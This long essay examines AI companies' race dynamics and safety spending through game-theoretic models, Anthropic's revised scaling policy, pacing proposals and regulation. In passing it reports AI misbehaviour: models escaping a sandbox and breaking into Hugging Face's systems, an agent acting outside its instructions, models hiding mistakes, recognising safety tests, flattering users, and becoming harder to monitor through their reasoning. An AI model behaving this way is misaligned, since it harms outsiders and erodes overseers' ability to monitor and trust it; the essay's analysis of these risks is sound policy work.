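A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s, so more safety makes a team slower. The team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(e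 × n), where μ is the highest possible capability and n is the number of teams. If the formula gives more than 1, each team chooses complete safety.

Suppose two fully hostile teams (n = 2, e = 1) with μ = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, from 50% to 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But its AI also becomes one percentage point likelier to cause a disaster in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. Its rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

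The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has a one-in-four chance of building an AI that works, down from one in two if both had kept full precautions. Neither team can fix this alone. If one returned to full precautions while its rival's safety level stayed at 0.5, it would win only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%.

The next table applies the model's formulas to other cases, all with μ = 1.

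| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. However, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five has this effect only once the risk is down to about 5% or less. Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous because it raises the value of beating the others.

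Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make teams less careful. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, has no particular reason to gamble on taking fewer precautions, but a team that knows it is weak does. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few when the runner-up is close.

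Every team in this model wants to avoid a disaster, and none is reckless by temperament, yet two teams can end up with a 50% chance of one. This strongly supports the view that competition decides, whatever leaders believe. But the risk also depends on another attitude, enmity, which is how much each team minds the other winning. When nobody knows any team's capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk for the same two teams from 50% to zero. In the model, then, a leader's concern about safety makes almost no difference, while leaders' attitudes toward one another matter a lot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei could in principle make the race safer by caring less about which of them wins.

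### Whether one company's restraint slows the others

The teams in that model choose once and never react. Real companies watch one another for years, so a careful company might set an example that its rivals follow, or it might let them get ahead. Three economic models published in 2026 differ on which is more likely.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the most hopeful paper on how competition affects safety. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts it toward speed. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Without such a commitment, firms above a certain number all keep racing even though the expected value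 of success has become negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Executives who warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology may be reasoning this way, and if so they need not be insincere.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much compute to put into capability research. A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When the three race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If only one company slows to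 the common pace, the others slow only part of the way. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) likewise concludes that a race stops only when the racers themselves bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much private liability that would require.

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and then set the strength of the competition so that his companies would race at the speed he had assumed. His percentages are therefore not forecasts, and his model can't be used to measure how strong competition really is. It does show how much the results depend on that strength. If arriving first were half as decisive, the companies would put 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

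Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give the most detailed account of when restraint holds. Two firms can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of it. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end for both. Let λ be the danger of racing past the safety level, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed. Then:

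- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), neither firm can be relied on to keep pacing, and both race;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not;
- in between, both racing and pacing are stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both (to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9), so good safety research makes restraint easier to sustain as well as making the models safer. The middle zone is (1 − g)β wide, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the more likely they are to be stuck in a race that neither wants.

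In the middle zone, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that will race regardless. The slowing firm earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, and even that is enough to deter a firm that maximizes profit. If the rival had slowed too, both would have gained.

In the middle zone, a leader who convinces a rival that he will really slow down can change the outcome for both. The prisoner's dilemma, the label in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), doesn't fit this case, because in that game racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so reassurance is useless. Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier still if firms counted society's losses as well as their own. So even here a leader's attitude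 can decide whether firms slow down, as long as the danger is neither too low nor too high to leave them a choice.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its internal models until release, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, could shorten that delay. This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because in their game teams choose only once and can use information only to judge when a gamble is worth taking, whereas teams that can respond to each other can also use it to detect when a rival has stopped holding back. The game with responses is probably more realistic, since AI companies release models every few months and study each other's closely.

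### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reproduces the original wording, which "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training of more powerful models if they advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

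The promise always included an exception, which widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

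The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It had previously committed to security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its more capable models, but the new version makes this a recommendation for the whole industry.

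Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions resembles the argument in the race models. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

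An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic would still delay. These include having a clear lead with a model that could dramatically speed up research, and being unable to match competitors' safeguards when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay. It makes no promise for when it is level with a careless rival. In the race models, a company faces the most pressure in that situation, and a promise would matter most there.

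Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's retreat from its old promise. They thought the promise had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. In their view, an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to help solve the shared problem, while reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying a release will not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modeled on Anthropic's, and might now use its retreat as an excuse. Williams and Freund became more positive on closer study, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that maintains a promise it won't honor, and they welcome the new requirement to publish a report on overall risk every three to six months.

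The episode only partly supports the second view. A company with unusually committed founders did give up its best-known safety promise and cite competition, but it was acting on a forecast. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while careless ones went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It could also have made a less demanding promise. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals whatever its rivals did. Guaranteeing a few dozen safety researchers would not make a company of Anthropic's size lose the race, so competition can explain why it dropped the pause but hardly why it promised no minimum in its place.

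By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. In its October share prospectus, the company again argued that any slowdown has to be industry-wide.

### Leaders look for a shared limit

By the summer of 2026, leaders of the top AI companies were asking for help to slow the race between them. Altman proposed an international body that could guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Within five weeks he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published plans for regulating the most capable models, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found remarkably similar. More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)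 in Fortune.

The second view predicts that leaders who are worried and feel trapped will make these appeals, but the appeals don't prove that the leaders are worried. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, which is as much a business reason as a moral one. Asking for a rule also demands much less of a company than following it before it exists.

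OpenAI made the most concrete proposal on November 30. Altman and Brockman, its president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and said developers could raise these limits as safeguards improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that it could reliably monitor its model's behavior. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to a November essay by Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

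Companies need a common measure to apply a shared limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided to publish its own progress on perplexity, even though this information is commercially sensitive. In the same post, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it was offering to shorten the time in which a company can pull ahead without its rivals seeing.

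Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on perplexity and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. This training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

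Kaplan's objection is serious, because a limit on the wrong quantity would only shift the competition to something else. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely, had published sensitive numbers about their models within a week, with no law requiring it. An agreement would be much harder, because neither company had said what would happen to a developer that broke the limit, and a standard that only those two followed would leave both exposed to competition from other developers.

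### What rivals did when OpenAI slowed down

The main reply to the second view is that companies in the same market made different choices in August 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training while Meta, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, was speeding up. If competition fully determined what companies do, two companies competing for many of the same customers should not have moved in opposite directions.

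Anthropic's response was closer to what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would predict. In September Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Altman answered, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and backed giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again that month. Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks followed at the end of November, nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause. It is impossible to tell how much of this was a response to OpenAI, because Anthropic had its own safety concerns and incidents to consider. But OpenAI's restraint didn't lead Anthropic to promise its investors a faster schedule, and Meta's speed didn't stop either company from pausing.

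A defender of the second view can answer that OpenAI had just suffered an accident. Altman described its models' sandbox escape in July as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A pause after a frightening and embarrassing failure may be ordinary self-protection, and any company might have done the same. OpenAI also stressed the "real competitive cost" of its September pause when it asked for common standards, which suggests that it didn't expect to keep accepting that disadvantage alone. It also stayed in the race, releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, only a few weeks after announcing the first slowdown. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab could responsibly go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum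 speed*).

Gan's formula for the contest gives a rough idea of how long a leader can delay without losing much chance of winning. In his baseline, a company that is level with two rivals has a one in three chance of winning the main commercial prize. If it finishes two weeks late, its chance falls to 32.6%, and if six weeks late, to about 31%. A full year's delay would cut it to about 17%. Even if arriving first mattered twice as much as Gan assumes, a six-week delay would lower the chance by less than five percentage points. These figures depend on his guesses about the strength of competition, and a short delay could do more harm if AI progress speeds up further AI research and small leads grow. They suggest that a leader who cares about safety can pause for a few weeks with little effect on the company's chances, but one who wanted to stop for a year would need the others to stop too.

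By this reasoning, every slowdown up to early December 2026 was small enough for a committed leader to sustain alone. Anthropic's next decision may be more informative. If the company extends its delay by several months while Meta and others keep training, it will have gone further than the second view allows.

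## The case that safety needs no separate budget

The third of the four views is that safety work needs no budget of its own because it pays for itself. On this view, a company that made its models safer would win customers, and its rivals would have to do the same to keep theirs. Competition would therefore lead companies to fund safety work rather than cut it.

There are two different arguments that safety needs no separate budget. The integration argument, made by some company executives, is that safety belongs inside the teams that build the models, and that customers will pay for it because it makes the product better. The competitiveness argument, made by some US officials, is that spending on speculative risks slows growth and helps China. The two are hard to combine, because safety work that improves products enough for customers to pay for it would do little to slow growth or help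 China.

### Safety inside the research and product teams

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the change in a memo and a statement, both quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so safety work had become harder to coordinate than ever. He said the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

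Chen makes a good point about timing. If a separate safety team tests a finished model and finds that it hides its mistakes, the company has already paid for the training and promised a launch date, and a proper fix may mean training the model again. A safety researcher working alongside the training team might have noticed months earlier that the model was being rewarded for hiding mistakes, when changing the rewards was still cheap.

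Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over the ChatGPT business in the same month. In November he said that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The move is probably the best evidence for integration at OpenAI, because no company would keep that many engineers waiting in a separate safety department, and the people who run a company's systems are well placed to secure them.

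But those engineers moved only after the break-in. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned in 2026, thinks the company usually works this way. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he argues that it relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Learning from released products works well for harms that are small, visible and reversible, but badly for those that are large, hidden and permanent. Robinson wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

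### Whether customers pay for safety

Anthropic has made the commercial case most often. Dario Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, which "value trust and reliability". According to Semafor's summary of the interview in *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he also argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI.

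The claim is plausible for many products. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments wants one that follows instructions, flags uncertain cases and ignores commands hidden in a fraudster's email. Safety researchers work on all of these problems, and developers can market the results as reliability.

Anthropic's sales are consistent with the claim. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that nearly 12,000 organizations now spend $100,000 or more a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. But much of that growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, and they may have chosen it only because it does these jobs well.

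Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so that admission means little. Anthropic's statement that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, is more informative. When the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz attributed this to customers' dislike of several of its models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a safeguard that made Anthropic store customers' data. If he is right, some customers spent less with Anthropic because of a safety measure.

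Customers can also like a product because of a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt something was off, but that it launched the model because users in small trials seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

### How much safety comes with capability

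The integration argument would be strongest if making models more capable also made them safer, which does happen. In 2022, OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, using a method that safety researchers had helped develop. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training made the small model both better aligned and more useful.

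In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined how general this overlap was. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities, and calculated how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. Results on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge followed it closely, so more capable models did better on them without any special safety work. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had a much weaker link to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

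A close link between capability and safety scores can also mean that the safety test measures the wrong thing. A quiz on common misconceptions partly tests factual knowledge, so a model that knows more facts will score better whether or not it is honest. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They wanted safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability does not solve.

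In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues measured models' honesty separately from their knowledge. They first asked each model neutral questions to establish its normal answer, then pressured it to say something else, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. Larger models answered the neutral questions more accurately, but they were not more honest under pressure.

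Newer models have brought new problems. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models may recognize safety tests, which limits what the tests can show. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, write in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff at the company investigated why it had become harder to monitor Astra-class models by reading their written reasoning.

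A company can expect ordinary product work to reduce factual errors and misunderstood instructions, but not to make a model resist misuse, limit its dangerous knowledge or keep it honest under pressure, so someone has to pay for work on those problems.

### Harms that customers do not suffer

Customers will pay to avoid harms that they suffer themselves, but they have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an external cost. Customers will fund a safeguard if it costs less than the losses it saves them, whereas society benefits from any safeguard that costs less than the losses it saves everybody.

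Suppose a company sells an AI agent to 1,000 businesses and is considering two safeguards, each costing $10 million a year. One stops the agent from deleting customers' files by mistake. The other detects hackers who use the agent to attack other organizations. Without the second safeguard, such an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost customers $100 million and outsiders $3 billion, which averages out to $2 million a year for customers and $60 million for outsiders. These figures are invented, and they assume the safeguards work perfectly.

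| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Customers' losses prevented | Outsiders' losses prevented | Will customers cover the cost? | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against deleting files | $10 million | $25 million | $1 million | Yes | $16 million |
| Against attacks on others | $10 million | $2 million | $60 million | No | $52 million |

The company can sell the file safeguard, and its product team would probably build it without being asked. The attack safeguard is worth more than three times as much to society, but it costs $10,000 per customer and saves each customer only $2,000. If the company adds the attack safeguard, it either loses $8 million a year or has to raise its prices, which lets a rival without the safeguard undercut it.

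Lawsuits could close the gap. The attack safeguard would be worth buying if the company expected to pay at least $8 million, or about 13%, of the outsiders' $60 million in average yearly losses. The same share of the losses from a single attack would be $400 million, which a large AI company could afford. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, relied partly on legal liability when he called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He said that companies may face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents and that unsafe labs should be shut down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Huang has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, because Nvidia sells most of the chips that one would leave idle.

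Liability deters companies only if victims can trace the harm and win in court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI disputes the allegations. Liability is also limited, because owners can't lose more than their company is worth. For Anthropic that limit is well over $1 trillion, so the threat of lawsuits could do a lot to prevent ordinary cyberattacks. But a severe pandemic could cost more than any AI company is worth, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

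Even among users, the people who pay are often not the ones at risk. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points out that Anthropic hopes individuals who like Claude will persuade their employers to buy it, while the company acknowledges in its prospectus that the effects of regular use on mental health are "not yet fully understood". An employer buying thousands of subscriptions has little reason to pay for research into how the chatbot affects lonely teenagers. Anthropic's founders evidently did not mean to leave everything to customers, since the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

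### A safeguard that customers resisted

Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026, when it announced that it would keep all customer data from its powerful Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help it spot new kinds of cyberattack. Many business customers were used to "zero retention", where the AI company stores nothing. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and would endanger its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Customers did complain, and OpenAI offers eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models.

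Customers stood to gain something from the policy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that some attackers steal a business's login details and use its account, which is hard to detect without monitoring. But many victims of an AI-assisted attack would be outsiders, while customers bore the whole loss of privacy.

On September 1 Anthropic announced a compromise designed with more than 100 customers. Customers would store the data on their own cloud services, and until the new system was ready, eligible customers could have zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. An early version of the system arrived in late November. Customers hold the encryption keys, and Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, it alerts both Anthropic and the customer, but only the customer can read the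 transcripts and decide how to respond. Metz reported that Anthropic expects the extra storage fees to be "immaterial".

This result supports the integration argument fairly well, because engineers who worked with customers made a safeguard much easier for those customers to accept. But Anthropic weakened the protection for nearly three months to achieve this. The new design also depends on customers investigating their own alerts, which a company with a hijacked account will want to do but a customer using the model for an attack will not. OpenAI is testing a system that would hide customers' prompts and the model's responses even from OpenAI itself.

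### Who sees the whole picture and who can refuse

Critics of integration also worry about authority. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded its preparedness team, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). But if separate specialists now cover that team's work, each can do a good job and still miss a danger that spans several of their areas. The Hugging Face break-in involved hacking skill, an agent acting outside its instructions and a weak sandbox. Three separate teams could each have considered their own part tolerable.

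A merged team may also find it harder to refuse a launch. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so when the two conflict she has to overrule part of her own organization. A separate head of safety could take the disagreement to the chief executive, who would have to hear it. Merging teams also saves money, so it is hard to judge the motive. Engadget reported that OpenAI described the preparedness changes as part of a "streamlining process" before its planned share sale.

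Defenders of integration reply that companies easily ignore separate teams. OpenAI had a separate alignment team in 2024, and its co-leader resigned complaining that the team lacked computing power. NASA had separate safety staff before the Columbia accident, but they depended on the shuttle program for money. Robinson's job was to report on safety, and after 12 launches he still thought the company was not careful enough. Even an excellent report may change nothing if the safety team learns about a model only a week before release.

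Both sides describe real failures, and a company can guard against both by putting the people who build safeguards inside the product teams and giving someone outside those teams the power to stop a launch. That outsider needs only a small staff, but the role requires a protected budget and accurate information from inside the teams. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else and need clear procedures and the freedom to raise concerns without fear. They wrote it during a dispute with their former employer, but their point applies especially to a company that has merged safety work into its product teams, where the person raising a concern often reports to the person whose launch it would delay.

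### Growth and national advantage

JD Vance, the US vice president, made the best-known version of the competitiveness argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. When large companies ask for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the companies. But he also said that safety concerns would not disappear altogether.

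David Sacks made both points as White House AI adviser. In August 2025 he wrote that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong, because no model had rapidly improved itself and left the others behind. That October he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. According to The National, President Trump went further in autumn 2026, calling anxieties about AI a "hoax" and arguing that regulation would put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

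The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't. But it is an objection to badly designed rules, and has little bearing on how much a company should spend on safety voluntarily. The claim that the risks are speculative has become harder to defend. Since Sacks wrote, OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems, and Claude has come to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development.

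Current spending on safety also seems to reduce national advantage only slightly. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety in its sample week. If it moved that share to capability research, and progress rose in proportion to compute, a year's progress would take about three weeks less. The competitiveness argument is stronger against a pause of a year or more that China did not join.

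In September 2026 Trump hosted the heads of leading technology companies at the White House, where they signed an agreement billed as "morally binding". It encourages each company to give an internal team the authority to check that its controls on AI models work, to hire an outside auditor, and to appoint an independent committee to oversee that team, The National reported. Customers are unlikely to pay extra for any of these, so the administration has asked companies for something close to a separate safety budget, even though it opposes AI regulation.

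## The case for binding rules instead of goodwill

The companies that signed the White House agreement can abandon it without a legal penalty. On the fourth view, every safety commitment that depends on goodwill has this weakness. A chief executive may lose interest or be replaced, and even a committed one may cut safety work when money runs short. A legal duty to fund that work would also bind the next chief executive. It would bind rivals too, so a company would no longer give them an advantage by being careful.

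Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to this view on OpenAI's board. They were among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and they left after the company reinstated him within days. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) treated OpenAI as the best case for self-governance, because a nonprofit controlled the business and the board's job was to protect the mission. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They also wrote that without outside oversight, even well-meant self-regulation "will end up unenforceable" (quoted in TIME, 2024).

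They had just lost a fight with Altman, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, rejected their account of it. One failed board is also weak evidence about boards in general. But whether or not Altman behaved badly, the argument requires only that a company depend on investors who want a return and that nobody outside the company can make it keep its promises.

Binding rules could take several forms, and each would affect an AI company's budget decisions differently. Suppose the head of safety wants several thousand chips that the head of training wants for the next model.

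### A fixed share for safety

If the law sets a minimum share for safety work, the head of safety doesn't have to argue for that amount, and the company only has to decide how to use it. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. That was an appeal to companies and public funders, whereas the AI Futures Project has sketched something closer to a law. Under its proposal, at least 25% of a company's compute would go to safety research, at least 70% to serving outside customers, and at most 5% to capability research. A company could also meet its safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

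One of the two safety shares is a third of research compute, and the other is 25% of total compute. If a company splits its compute equally between research and customers, the first is about 17% of its total compute and the second is half of its research compute. Either would be a very large increase for Anthropic, which put about 6% of its research compute into safety in its sample week.

A safety minimum wouldn't necessarily slow capability research, because the company could take the compute from serving customers instead. The table shows rough estimates, based on Gan's model, of how several rules would affect the speed of capability progress. In the model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and the speed of its capability progress varies with the square root of the capability share.

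| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Speed of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 45% | 100% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 25% for safety, taken from capability research | 30% | 25% | 45% | 77% |
| 25% for safety and 70% for customers | 5% | 25% | 70% | 32% |

In the last case, the AI Futures Project expects safety research to help capabilities about as much as an extra 5% of compute, which would raise the speed to about 45%. A company that disliked the rule would probably choose the option in the second row if it could, and its customers would get slower service.

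Even that version might help. Gan finds that taking compute from customers and using it early for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe in his scenario from an assumed 75% to 51%. The best rule he tested that also took compute from capability research gave a result within a percentage point of this. This suggests that safety research can be worth funding even when it doesn't slow anyone's capability research.

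Someone would also have to check the share of compute that goes to safety. The AI Futures Project proposes outside auditors with extensive access to company systems. They wouldn't have to judge which projects count as safety, because a company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on its safety compute, and nearly all the code. If it secretly tried to improve its next model this way, its own chips would be doing work that also helped every competitor.

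Requiring publication is a clever answer to relabeling because it relies more on the company's self-interest than on an auditor's judgment. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company that has to publish its experiments may not want to run them on its production code, so the safety research may become less relevant to the systems people use. Publication also can't stop an indifferent company from filling its quota with large, pointless experiments. And although a minimum share guarantees chips for safety research, the company still decides whether its best researchers get to use them.

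The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it ended up advancing capabilities. Regulators would raise the share toward 25% once the publication rules worked.

### Duties that leave the amount to the company

Other rules set no figure but require a company to do certain safety work, or to give the people responsible for it what they need. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, does this most directly. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for severe risks throughout the company, and to give the people responsible suitable staff, money, information and compute. They also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include leaders who explain the safety rules clearly, and anonymous surveys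 in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. Zohar used questionnaires to measure something similar in factories.

If a company has a duty to give safety work suitable resources, its head of safety can argue that refusing the team's request for chips might put the company in breach. The head of training can answer that the present budget is already suitable. The company will usually settle the point itself, because a regulator would have to know a lot about its research to overrule it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes mounting doubts about whether European regulators have the resources to enforce the AI Act. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

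California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, and give employees a confidential way to raise concerns. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. A company therefore has to pay for some testing and staff, and it can be fined for breaking a published promise. But the company writes the framework and can later weaken it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

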